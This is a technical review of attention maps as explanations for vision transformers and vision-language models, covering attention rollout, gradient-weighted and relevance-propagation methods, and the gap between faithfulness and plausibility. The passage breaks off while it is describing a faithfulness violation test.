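# Attention maps as explanations of vision transformers: noise, faithfulness and the detection of changes after fine-tuning

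## What an attention map is and what it is used to claim

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. In each layer, it computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each square draws on every other. An attention map is a heatmap of these weights laid over the image, bright where the weights are high. Researchers publish these maps as evidence of what a model relies on, and pairs of maps from before and after further training as evidence of what the training changed. Anyone with access to the model can read off the weights, but judging whether they support such conclusions requires some knowledge of how they are computed.

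### From patches to attention weights

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies a design from language processing to images. In language processing, the input is a sequence of word-like units called tokens. The vision transformer makes its tokens from pieces of an image. An image of H by W pixels, cut into squares P pixels wide, yields N = HW/P² patches. At 224 by 224 pixels, 32-pixel patches give a 7 by 7 grid, or 49 patches, and 16-pixel patches give a 14 by 14 grid, or 196. A learned projection turns each patch's pixels into a vector (768 numbers long in the "Base" model), and the model adds a learned vector for the patch's position to produce a patch token. The model also places a CLS (short for "classification") token at the front of the sequence, which brings the total to 197 tokens with 16-pixel patches. The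 CLS token does not correspond to any part of the image. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and takes in information from the patches as it passes through the model. Its final state is the input to the classifier.

The tokens pass through a stack of layers (12 in the Base model). Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small two-layer network that transforms each token separately. Each block adds its output to the token's existing vector. This addition, called the residual connection, lets a token keep its earlier content even in a layer where nearly all its attention weight is on other tokens.

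The attention block multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into Q, K and V, and d the length of a query, the output is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The product QKᵀ contains one score for each pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the dimension d of these vectors. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total of its row, so every row contains positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors.

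If one row has four tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1. They add up to 12.11, so the weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The tokens that scored 0 still get 8% each because softmax never gives exactly zero. Each weight is a share of the total, so it depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. If only the top score changes, from 2 to 3, the weights become 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04, and the second token's weight halves. A region can therefore appear to lose attention on a map even though its own score hasn't changed.

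A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The Base model has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so a single image produces 144 attention matrices, each 197 by 197. To draw a map, one usually takes the CLS token's row from one matrix, drops the CLS token's weight on itself, arranges the other 196 numbers in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The enlargement produces the smooth contours seen in such pictures. *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022), a tutorial for the programming library Keras, draws one such map for each head in the last layer. Other methods average the heads, multiply matrices across layers (attention rollout) or weight the attention by gradients, and the picture changes with the method.

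### Two kinds of map in a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes in images and text and writes answers. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and much-copied example built from an existing image encoder and an existing language model. The encoder, CLIP's vision transformer, turns the image into patch vectors. A learned matrix projects each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the projected patches, or image tokens, in one sequence with the words of the question. The same three parts, with a small MLP in place of the matrix, still appear in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) and in the summary of the Qwen 2.5 VL models in *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

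A vision-language model has attention in both its image encoder and its language model, so "the attention map" is ambiguous. *LearnPruner* (Takezoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows both kinds of map for LLaVA-1.5. One is the CLS token's attention in the encoder's second-to-last layer, and the other is the attention that the 576 image tokens receive in the language model's 12th layer. Every token in the encoder can attend to every other, while a mask in the language model prevents tokens from attending to later ones. LLaVA's encoder doesn't receive the user's question, so its map for a given photograph is the same for every question. A map taken from an answer token can vary with the question and from one word of the answer to the next.

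*Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) describes how to draw the second kind. One picks a text token, a layer and a head, keeps only the weights on image tokens, reshapes them into a grid and enlarges it. This discards the weights on the words of the prompt and of the answer so far, which are in the same row and count toward its sum of 1. A map rescaled to full brightness can therefore show only a small fraction of the token's total attention. Maps can also have coarse resolution. The encoder of Google's Gemma 3, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines with rollout maps, takes an 896 by 896 pixel image and passes on only 256 tokens, about one for every 56 by 56 pixels.

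### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, the base model, usually on a narrower task. Full fine-tuning updates all of the weights, which takes a lot of memory and computation for large models. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposes freezing the original weights and learning a small correction. For a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a matrix B of size m by r and a matrix A of size r by n, where r, the rank, is far smaller than m or n. The model then uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2%. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. After training, BA can be added into W₀ to give a model of the same shape as the base model, so any script that draws attention maps for the base model also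 works on the fine-tuned one.

The effect of fine-tuning on attention maps depends on which matrices it updates. Only queries and keys determine the attention weights, so if LoRA adapts only the value matrices, the first adapted layer produces exactly the same attention map as before for a given image. Its output differs, however, so the maps of later layers can change. Liu and colleagues kept LLaVA's image encoder frozen throughout training, so the encoder's maps are identical before and after, however much the rest of the system changed. The training of Qwen 2.5 VL, by contrast, includes a stage that updates the encoder, projector and language model together.

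### Why the maps became popular

One advantage of an attention map is that it takes only a single run of the model. The obvious alternative, hiding one part of the image at a time and observing the output, takes 65 runs on an 8 by 8 grid, according to *AnswerMap* (2026). That paper, which is about a rival method, calls attention the most common lens on where a transformer looks.

The maps can also look remarkably good. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained vision transformers without labels using DINO, a method that teaches a network to give matching outputs for different crops of one image. In the last layer, the CLS token's attention traced the outlines of objects. They kept the patches that held 60% of the attention and measured how well that area overlapped with hand-drawn object outlines. On a scale where 100 is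 a perfect match, the DINO model scored 45.9, the same architecture trained with labels 27.3, and a random baseline 22.0. The quality of these well-known maps therefore depends more on how DINO trains a model than on attention itself. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found the same split across more models: several self-supervised ones matched DINO, while the later layers of label-trained models and of CLIP, the family that supplied LLaVA's encoder, did much worse. The overlap score also only compares a map with a person's idea of where the object is, so it doesn't test whether the model's output depends on that area.

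### Three claims from one picture

A classifier for breast scans might output "malignant", with a heatmap that is brightest over a lesion. People use such heatmaps to make three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim made from an attention map only describes the weights, for example that in a particular layer and head, most of the CLS token's attention weight was on the patches over the lesion. The weights are enough to establish this if whoever made the map states the layer, the head or the averaging rule, and any rescaling.

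Using the map as an explanation adds the claim that the output depended on the lesion. This is a causal claim, so testing it requires an intervention, such as changing or hiding the lesion and comparing the effect on the output with that of hiding an equally large area elsewhere. The attention weights alone are not enough, partly because raw attention is the same for every possible output. The map behind "malignant" is also the map behind the probability that the model gave to "benign". A map that correctly describes where the model attended also does not always explain the output. *AnswerMap* greyed out the eighth of the image with the most attention in the language model. This changed 18.8% of the correct answers to questions about text in photographs, compared with 8.2% for a random area. For general questions about photographs, it changed 3.0% of the correct answers, compared with 4.5%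 for a random area.

A claim to have detected a change says that fine-tuning altered what the model depends on, for example from the border of the scan to the lesion. Attention maps that look different before and after fine-tuning are not enough to establish this. The claim requires evidence of what each model depends on, gathered on the same images. It also requires a rough estimate of how much two models differ when nothing relevant has changed, for example between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed.

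Authors easily move from one claim to another, often within a sentence. Gosthipaty and Paul start from the fact that a weight quantifies how important a key is to a query, which concerns two tokens in one head, and conclude that the weights determine "which part of the image is important". *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) presents its maps as highlighting "which semantic region the model relies on". Its comparison model, with a standard projector, puts high attention on the same few tokens whatever the query. Read the same way, that map would mean that the comparison model relies on those tokens for every question, but the paper treats the pattern as obscuring the evidence the model is using. It is hard to see what justifies treating the tidy map as evidence of reliance and the untidy one as noise, except that the tidy map looks right. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*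 (2026) compares a modified LLaVA with the original on the assumption that a higher attention weight on the image indicates a greater contribution from it, and the comparison is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, describe a case that should worry clinicians, in which a heatmap is plausible because it covers the lesion, where a radiologist would look, but unfaithful because altering the highlighted region barely changes the prediction. The reverse also happens,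 when a model relies on an irrelevant feature of the scan and a faithful map highlights that feature, which seems implausible to people who expected it to highlight a lesion.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether a map makes sense measures only its plausibility. People cannot judge whether the map is faithful, because they would need to know how the model reached its output, and if they knew that, they would not need the map. Showing that people make better decisions with the maps does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though every explanation was false.

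Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, consider plausibility as important as faithfulness and score their maps against recordings of where people looked in the same images. They hold that a map can give a user insight without being strictly faithful, which may be true if the aim is to form a hunch about a model. But agreement with human gaze is not evidence that a model's output depended on a region, and the explanation and detection claims both rest on that dependence.

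Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, and nobody can observe it directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating it an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model. In the breast-scan study, the ranking of the two best methods also depended on how Poolpol and colleagues hid the patches.

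## Computing a map: layers, heads, rollout and gradients

Turning a model's attention weights into one image requires choosing a layer, a head or a rule for combining heads, a token whose row to display, a method for upsampling the patch grid, and a colour scale. Attention rollout and some gradient-based methods combine all the layers instead of choosing one, but they rely on assumptions about how information moves from one layer to the next.

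### Layer, head and query token

The last layer is the usual choice, and Caron and colleagues drew their DINO maps from its separate heads. It is a good choice for a model that classifies from the CLS token, because it is the last place where that token takes in information from the patches. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) compared single layers within its own gradient-based method. The layer closest to the output scored 59.9 out of 100 for overlap with object outlines, and a layer near the input scored 39.1.

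By the last layer, a patch token no longer represents only its own square of the image. It has taken in information from other patches in every earlier layer, so a high weight on it may be due to information from elsewhere in the image. The weights can also become more uniform with depth. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer text model to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural, and found that the weights were almost uniform above the third layer.

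The best layer also depends on how the model was trained. *Teaching Matters* found that the early and middle layers of CLIP and of models trained with labels traced objects about as well as those of self-supervised models, but the later layers did not. The choice of head matters more in early layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head attends and found that some heads in the early layers covered much of the image while others stayed close to the query patch. In the second half of the network, most heads attended widely.

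Averaging the heads produces one map without an arbitrary choice of head, but it can hide a strong signal. Suppose one of 12 heads gives a patch a weight of 0.60 and the other 11 give it 0.005, which is about what each of 196 patches would get if attention were even. The mean is 0.055, the maximum 0.60 and the minimum 0.005. Taking the maximum preserves the strong signal but also any stray high weight from another head, while the minimum highlights only patches that every head weights highly.

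Showing one head avoids the blurring, but the choice of head shouldn't depend on how its map looks. *Teaching Matters* reports the single best head in each layer, which makes sense for testing whether any head traces objects. Publishing the tidiest of a Base model's 144 maps, however, selects for plausibility and gives little evidence of what the model relies on.

In a model that classifies from the CLS token, that token is the natural query. A patch token's row shows where that patch collected its information, and the rows of all the patch tokens can be averaged into one map. In *Teaching Matters*, this average traced objects about as well as the CLS row, and for CLIP it did much better in the final layer. That improvement is a reason for caution. If a model's output comes only from the CLS token, the last layer's patch rows cannot affect it, because the patch tokens are not used after that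 layer. A map made from those rows can therefore outline the object well using weights that made no difference to the prediction.

### From a grid of weights to a picture

At 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches, each weight covers 256 pixels. Nearest-neighbour enlargement gives all 256 the same colour, so the picture is blocky and shows the map's true resolution. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) enlarges its maps this way. Bilinear interpolation, which Chefer and colleagues use, blends neighbouring values. It shows 0.06 halfway between the centres of two patches with weights of 0.02 and 0.10, although the model never computed that number. The smooth version is easier to look at, but its contours can suggest that the model picked out the edge of an ear or a lesion when it only weighted a square containing that edge.

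The colour scale can mislead more seriously. Most scripts use min-max scaling, which subtracts the map's smallest value and divides by the range, so that the values run from 0 to 1. A map with nearly even attention, whose weights run from 0.0050 to 0.0053, then gets the same darkest and brightest colours as one whose weights run from 0.001 to 0.3. Printing the original minimum and maximum beside each map shows the difference. Scaling maps from two models separately also hides any difference in their overall levels.

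Some scripts also discard low weights. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) used a public rollout script that offers the mean, maximum or minimum over heads and a "discard ratio", which the study set at 80%. In the example pictures, the plain average looks uninformative, while discarding 90% of the weights makes the map crisp. But this crispness comes from the setting, because keeping the top fifth of a 14 by 14 map always leaves about 39 bright patches, even if the model attended almost evenly to all 196.

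When a method produces negative values, the user must also decide how to handle them. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, take absolute values before min-max scaling to compare where 13 methods place their scores. On a map for human readers, absolute values make evidence against a class look the same as evidence for it, while a two-colour scale centred on zero keeps them distinct.

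### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input tokens. They simplify each layer to its attention weights and its residual connection, ignoring everything else. If V is the stack of token vectors and A the attention matrix averaged over heads, the layer turns V into V + AV, or (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix (1s on the diagonal, 0s elsewhere). Each row of A + I sums to 2, so they halve it. Starting from R₀ = I, the calculation for layer L is

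R_L = ½(A_L + I)R_(L−1)

Each row of R_L estimates how much of a token's content after layer L came from each input token. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each route from the token back to a given input token, then sums these products over all such routes.

Take a model with two layers and three tokens: CLS and the patches p1 and p2. In layer 1, the attention weights on (CLS, p1, p2) are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for CLS, (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for p1 and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for p2. Adding the identity and halving gives

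- CLS: (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)
- p1: (0.05, 0.55, 0.4)
- p2: (0.05, 0.05, 0.9)

In layer 2, the CLS row is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), which becomes (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). To find how much of the final CLS token comes from p2, we multiply each of these three numbers by the share of p2 in the matching token after layer 1, then add the products: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.245. The same calculation for the other inputs gives a final CLS row of (0.38, 0.375, 0.245).

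A map drops the CLS token's own share, so p2 has 0.245 of the remaining 0.62, or about 40% of the patch attention. In the last layer alone, it has 0.1 of 0.8, or 12.5%. The shares differ because p1 had already taken in information from p2 in layer 1. When the CLS token attended heavily to p1 in layer 2, it indirectly drew on p2, and this route supplies 0.14 of the 0.245.

The result depends heavily on the weight given to the residual connection. Multiplying the same two attention matrices without the identity raises p2's share from 40% to 77%. Mehri and colleagues note that some methods omit the identity, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues don't mention it in their short description of rollout in the original vision transformer paper. Omitting only the factor of ½, as Chefer and colleagues do, is harmless because it doubles every number once per layer, and rescaling the finished map removes the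 difference.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) gives a complete recipe of a type now common. It averages the 12 heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix, rescales each row to sum to 1, and multiplies the matrices from first layer to last. It then takes the CLS row, enlarges the 14 by 14 grid with bilinear interpolation, and applies min-max scaling. The paper uses rollout rather than a last-layer map because rollout accounts for the cumulative flow of information to the CLS token.

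That is an advantage, and in Abnar and Zuidema's small text model, rollout matched the effect of removing words much better than last-layer attention did (rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.29). But rollout assumes that tokens mix in proportion to their attention weights. It leaves out the value vectors and the MLP blocks, treats all heads alike and, as Chefer and colleagues point out, cannot separate contributions that support a prediction from those that oppose it. Each step also replaces rows with weighted averages of earlier rows, so over many layers the rows tend to become more alike and the map flatter.

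Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow that could pass from a token to each input. Each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the worked example, the flow is 0.5 to p2 and 0.7 to p1, so p2's share is 42%, close to rollout's 40%. Flow did slightly better than rollout in several of their comparisons, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments because it was too slow.

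In a language model that masks later tokens, rollout is biased toward early tokens, which collect more attention because every later token can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. The rollout baseline in *DEX-AR* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, takes the row of the latest generated token, keeps only the entries for image tokens and adds up the maps over the whole answer. Its formulas make each row sum to 1 but contain no correction for position. If the image tokens run from the top left to the bottom right, such a map would probably favour the top of the image somewhat, whatever the image shows.

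### Gradient-weighted attention

Rollout, like raw attention, is class-agnostic, meaning that its map is the same whichever class is being explained. Both methods use only the attention weights, which the model computes before its classifier scores any class. Replacing the classifier with one trained on different labels could therefore change every prediction without changing either map. A class-specific method has to include the chosen class's score in its calculation.

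Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, do this with gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which the score would change if that weight rose slightly. For a vision transformer the method has five steps:

1. Run the image through the model and save the attention matrix A of every head in every layer.
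2. Choose a class and compute the gradient ∇A of its score with respect to each attention weight.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, replace negative products with zero and average over the heads. This gives one matrix Ā per layer.
4. Start with R = I and, from the first layer to the last, replace R with R + ĀR.
5. Draw the CLS row of R as a heatmap, in the same way as a row of raw attention.

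In the earlier example, the CLS row of layer 2 gave p1 a weight of 0.7 and p2 a weight of 0.1. Suppose the model has one head and the image contains a cat and a dog. If the gradients of the "cat" score are 1 for p1 and −2 for p2, multiplying the weights by the gradients gives 0.7 and −0.2, and only p1 remains after step 3. If the gradients of the "dog" score are −1 and 3, the products are −0.7 and 0.3, and only p2 remains. The two maps highlight different patches even though the attention weights are the same.

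The gradient also accounts for parts of the model that rollout ignores, because it depends on the value vector that the weight multiplies and on everything that later layers do with the result. If a patch has a value vector of zero, changing the attention on it has no effect, so its gradient is zero and the patch drops out of that layer's contribution to the map, however high its weight. The gradient only estimates the effect of small changes, and it treats each weight as separately adjustable, although softmax forces the other weights to shrink when one grows.

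Step 3 discards all evidence against the class, a limitation that Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) criticise in *AttnLRP*. It does this before averaging, so positive and negative contributions from different heads don't cancel. If one head contributes 0.3 and another −0.3, their plain average is 0, but the method gives 0.15. A bright patch may therefore have had no net effect on the score.

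Step 4 resembles rollout, since R + ĀR equals (I + Ā)R. Unlike in rollout, the rows of Ā don't sum to 1, and Chefer and colleagues observe that the gradients usually make the entries small. When the entries are very small, products across several layers are close to zero, and the result is close to a sum of the layers' maps. The same rule applies to models that process image and text tokens in one sequence. For models with separate attention between an image stream and a text stream, the 2021 paper adds rules that track image-to-text and text-to-image relevance.

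Their 2020 method was more complicated because step 3 multiplied the gradients by relevance scores propagated back from the output, instead of by the attention weights. For pictures with objects from two classes, it gave a different map for each class, while most of the methods they compared gave nearly the same map for both. The methods that gave nearly identical maps included versions of relevance propagation that start from a class score. Starting from a class score makes class-specific maps possible but doesn't guarantee them, so one still has to check that the maps differ.

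Grad-CAM, a popular method from convolutional networks, is also class-specific. It weights each feature map in a late layer by the average gradient of a class score over that map, then keeps the positive part of the weighted sum. A vision transformer has no single obvious feature map to use. Chefer and colleagues apply the method to the CLS token's attention in the last layer. Nishankar and colleagues apply it to the patch-token vectors at the input of the last block, because the final patch tokens receive no gradient when the classifier reads only the CLS token. "Grad-CAM" can therefore refer to different calculations in different papers on vision transformers.

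### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score of one class among the inputs, working backward through every operation in the model. Its main principle is conservation, which means that the total relevance should stay the same from one layer to the next, so that each patch's final number is a share of the score.

For a linear step, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives each input relevance in proportion to its contribution to the output. If an output is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = 4 and carries a relevance of 4, the first input gets 6 and the second gets −2. Negative shares let LRP show evidence against a class. The residual connection is also a sum, so the same rule divides its relevance between the attention or MLP block and the vector that bypassed it.

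Attention is harder because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the image, and because softmax is not linear. AttnLRP, the version by Achtibat and colleagues, adds rules for both. In the product of attention weights and values, each term's relevance goes half to the weight and half to the value. For softmax, they approximate the function by a straight line around its current input. If x_i is a score before softmax, s_i the resulting attention weight and R_i the relevance arriving at that weight, the score receives

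x_i(R_i − s_i ΣR_j)

where the sum runs over all the weights in the row. The rule passes relevance on to the queries and keys, and so covers the reasons why a weight was high as well as what it carried. Conservation is looser here. Softmax gives even weights when all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues let a constant term absorb part of the relevance. They pass relevance unchanged through the normalization step and through functions that act on one number at a time.

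In vision transformers, AttnLRP maps are noisy unless the linear layers use the γ-rule, which favours positive contributions. The γ-rule appears to matter more than the treatment of softmax. On a Base model, it raised the faithfulness score of CP-LRP, an older variant that passes no relevance through softmax, from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP with the same rule scored 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues say tuning γ remains crucial for accurate results, so a published AttnLRP map should state the value used.

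AttnLRP needs about as much computation as one backward pass and covers the values and MLPs that attention maps leave out. But *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encoding, which breaks conservation. In a vision transformer, some of the relevance belongs to the position vector added to each patch, so a map of the pixels alone misses it. According to *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), patch embeddings and attention also often create regular artifacts in pixel-level explanations, which is why many methods stay at the level of patches.

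### Filtering, skipping and reweighting

Recent variants mostly try to remove noise from rollout or replace its assumptions. RFEM, by Ayyar and colleagues, performs a separate rollout for each head instead of averaging the heads first. It then keeps only the values that exceed that head's mean by K standard deviations and sets them to 1. Finally, it adds up the heads, giving more weight to those with a higher maximum. A class-specific version multiplies the attention by its gradients before the rollout.

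The filter suppresses flat heads that would dilute an average. But RFEM multiplies head 1 of one layer by head 1 of the next, and the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Reordering the heads in a layer, together with the matching parts of the matrix that combines their outputs, can change the RFEM map without changing the model's predictions. Abnar and Zuidema had already warned that analysing heads separately requires accounting for how layers mix the heads' outputs.

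Other variants change how layers combine. Mehri and colleagues found that early layers make maps noisy and that, for some methods, multiplying small numbers across layers shrinks the result to almost zero. Their SkipPLUS runs a chosen explanation method from each layer in the second half of the model and adds up the results. In *FocusViT*, Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026) weight the attention by its gradients, give more influence to heads with larger gradients, and then add the layers together. They choose the starting layer by maximising a faithfulness score on a validation set, so a good result on the same kind of test partly reflects that choice. The paper's formula uses the gradient of the loss, while its introduction refers to sensitivity to class scores. With the usual cross-entropy loss, these point in opposite directions for the target class, so anyone implementing FocusViT should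 check the sign.

In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed half share that rollout gives to the residual connection with a share estimated for each image and layer from the size of the activations and gradients on the two paths. They also favour heads whose attention is concentrated on few tokens. This choice is more questionable, because a head can focus sharply on something irrelevant.

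### Architectures without a global attention matrix

Rollout needs attention matrices that connect the same set of tokens in every layer, and a row from which to read the result. Many newer vision models lack both. Nishankar and colleagues tested seven transformer backbones and could run rollout on only one, the plain ViT-B/16. The other six have no global CLS token, and their attention works differently:

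- Swin computes attention within small windows, so no single matrix connects all the patches. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) leaves rollout out for its Swin model for this reason, and because Swin's classifier averages the final features instead of reading a CLS token.
- PVT-v2 shrinks the set of keys and values, so its matrices have fewer columns than rows and cannot simply be multiplied in sequence.
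- MaxViT alternates between attention in local blocks and attention over a sparse grid.
- MobileViT mixes convolutions with transformer layers.
- EfficientViT, which the benchmark includes in two sizes, uses linear attention and has no softmax matrix to read.

The missing CLS token is a smaller obstacle than the windowed attention. If a model has global attention and averages its patch tokens at the end, one can average the rollout rows of those tokens instead of using the CLS row. Papers also differ on which models they apply rollout to. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) lists Swin among the models examined with Grad-CAM and a gradient-based form of rollout. Readers of a rollout map of Swin need to know how the windows were combined, because standard rollout has no rule for combining them.

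Nishankar and colleagues also restricted AttnLRP to ViT-B/16 because the released software has no rules for the other kinds of attention. This is a limit of the software more than of relevance propagation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the individual operations that a programming library records when it runs a model, which could avoid the need for separate rules for each architecture. Grad-CAM runs on all seven backbones, but on the larger EfficientViT its brightest point fell inside the object's bounding box less often than a random point would.

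| Method | What it uses | Class-specific? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Weights from one layer | No | Other layers, values, MLPs and the classifier |
| Attention rollout | Head-averaged weights from all layers, with a fixed share for the residual connection | No | Values, MLPs, differences between heads, and whether a contribution helps or hurts |
| Attention flow | The same weights, treated as capacities | No | The same as rollout; very slow with many tokens |
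| Grad-CAM on attention | Last-layer CLS attention and class gradients | Yes | Earlier layers and negative evidence |
| Gradient-weighted attention (2021) | Weights and class gradients from all layers | Yes | Negative evidence and the effects of large changes |
| AttnLRP | A class score, propagated back through all operations | Yes | Relevance absorbed by constant terms, and position vectors |
| RFEM | A separate rollout for each head, then a threshold | Only in its gradient version | Values below the threshold, and how layers mix heads |
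| FocusViT | Gradient-weighted attention, summed from a chosen layer | Yes | Early layers, negative evidence and indirect routes between patches |

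## Why a patch can receive much attention and matter little

An attention weight sets how much of a patch's value vector a token takes in. It doesn't determine what that vector contains or how later layers use it. A patch can therefore be the brightest on the attention map and have almost no influence on the output.

### A high weight on a small value

Suppose a model is scoring a photograph for the class "cat". In one head of the last layer, the CLS token attends to three patches, which show a wall, a dog's ear and a cat's eye. Each patch's value vector raises or lowers the cat score by some amount per unit of attention weight, and the patch's contribution to the score is its weight times that amount.

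| Patch | Attention weight | Effect on the score per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Dog's ear | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.30 |
| Cat's eye | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

Overall, the head lowers the cat score by 0.04. The wall has the largest attention weight, six times that of the cat's eye, but the smallest effect on the score, less than a third of the eye's.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this observation into a method called norm-based analysis. They write a head's output for token i as

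y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where α_ij is the weight on token j, and f(x_j) is token j's value vector after the matrix that combines the heads. Instead of α alone, they measure the length (norm) of the whole product αf(x). In the example, treating each effect as a vector with a single number, the lengths are 0.06, 0.30 and 0.20, so the wall drops from first place to last.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model built from the same kind of layers as a vision transformer. BERT puts very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet earlier researchers had found that changing those weights barely affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are high (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancel. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and across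 all tokens the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean. Weight and contribution therefore agree fairly well for most tokens, but they differ for the tokens with the largest weights, which a reader of a map notices first.

*Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to images. Its method, TokenTM, multiplies each attention weight by two factors. The first is the ratio of the token's length after the value transformation to its length before. The second is larger when the transformation barely changes the token's direction. This second factor is harder to justify, because a vector that points in a new direction may be adding information that the receiving token lacked.

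In a test on a Base model, adding the length factor raised the overlap with object outlines from 58.3 to 59.6, and adding the direction factor raised it to 60.3. These gains are small, but they probably understate the importance of the value vectors, because the version without either factor already multiplied the weights by class gradients, which also depend on those vectors.

Length also doesn't show which class a vector affects. If the cat score depends only on a vector's first coordinate, a value vector of (0.1, 5) has a length of about 5 but raises the score by only 0.1 per unit of attention weight. Length also has no sign, so in the example it ranks the dog's ear first without showing that the ear lowers the cat score.

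### Contributions that count against the output

Because softmax weights are always positive, telling support from opposition requires measuring each contribution along the direction that represents the class.

CLIP makes it fairly easy to measure how much each patch contributes to a classification, because it classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of text descriptions. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits the image vector into a sum of terms, one for each patch, head and layer. Each term is the attention weight times the transformed patch token. The term's dot product with the vector for "an image of a dog" gives a signed score, and adding up a patch's scores over heads and layers gives that patch's value in the map.

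These maps scored 54.5 for overlap with object outlines, compared with 43.8 for raw attention and 40.6 for rollout. Not all of the improvement comes from including the values, because the contribution maps are also specific to a class, and Gandelsman and colleagues subtract an average map over all classes from them. Regardless of the overlap score, the contributions have the advantage of adding up to the quantity being explained.

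Whole heads can also reduce a model's performance on a task. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed the 144 heads of a Chinese version of CLIP one at a time. They cut each head's weights on image patches to a tenth and rescaled each row to sum to 1, which moved most of the weight to the CLS token. Suppressing the most harmful head raised the model's average recall in finding the image that matched a caption from 79.9% to 81.1%. The best of 144 results will look good partly by luck, but suppressing all the individually harmful heads together also raised recall on a separate test set, from 81.1% to 82.6%.

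Whether a head is harmful depends on the images. In another experiment with the original CLIP, Lin and colleagues used ordinary photographs to choose which heads to suppress. Suppressing them raised the share of searches that returned the right image first from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images, but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% for non-natural ones. The model might therefore use the evidence in a bright region of one of these heads' maps well in one setting and badly in another.

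### The faithfulness violation test

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, a different group from the one that built LLaVA, measured how often explanations get the direction of influence wrong. Their test has three steps:

1. Find the input with the largest explanation score, ignoring its sign.
2. Remove that input and record the change in the model's confidence in its original answer.
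3. Count a violation if the sign of the score was wrong, for example if the score was positive but confidence rose after the removal.

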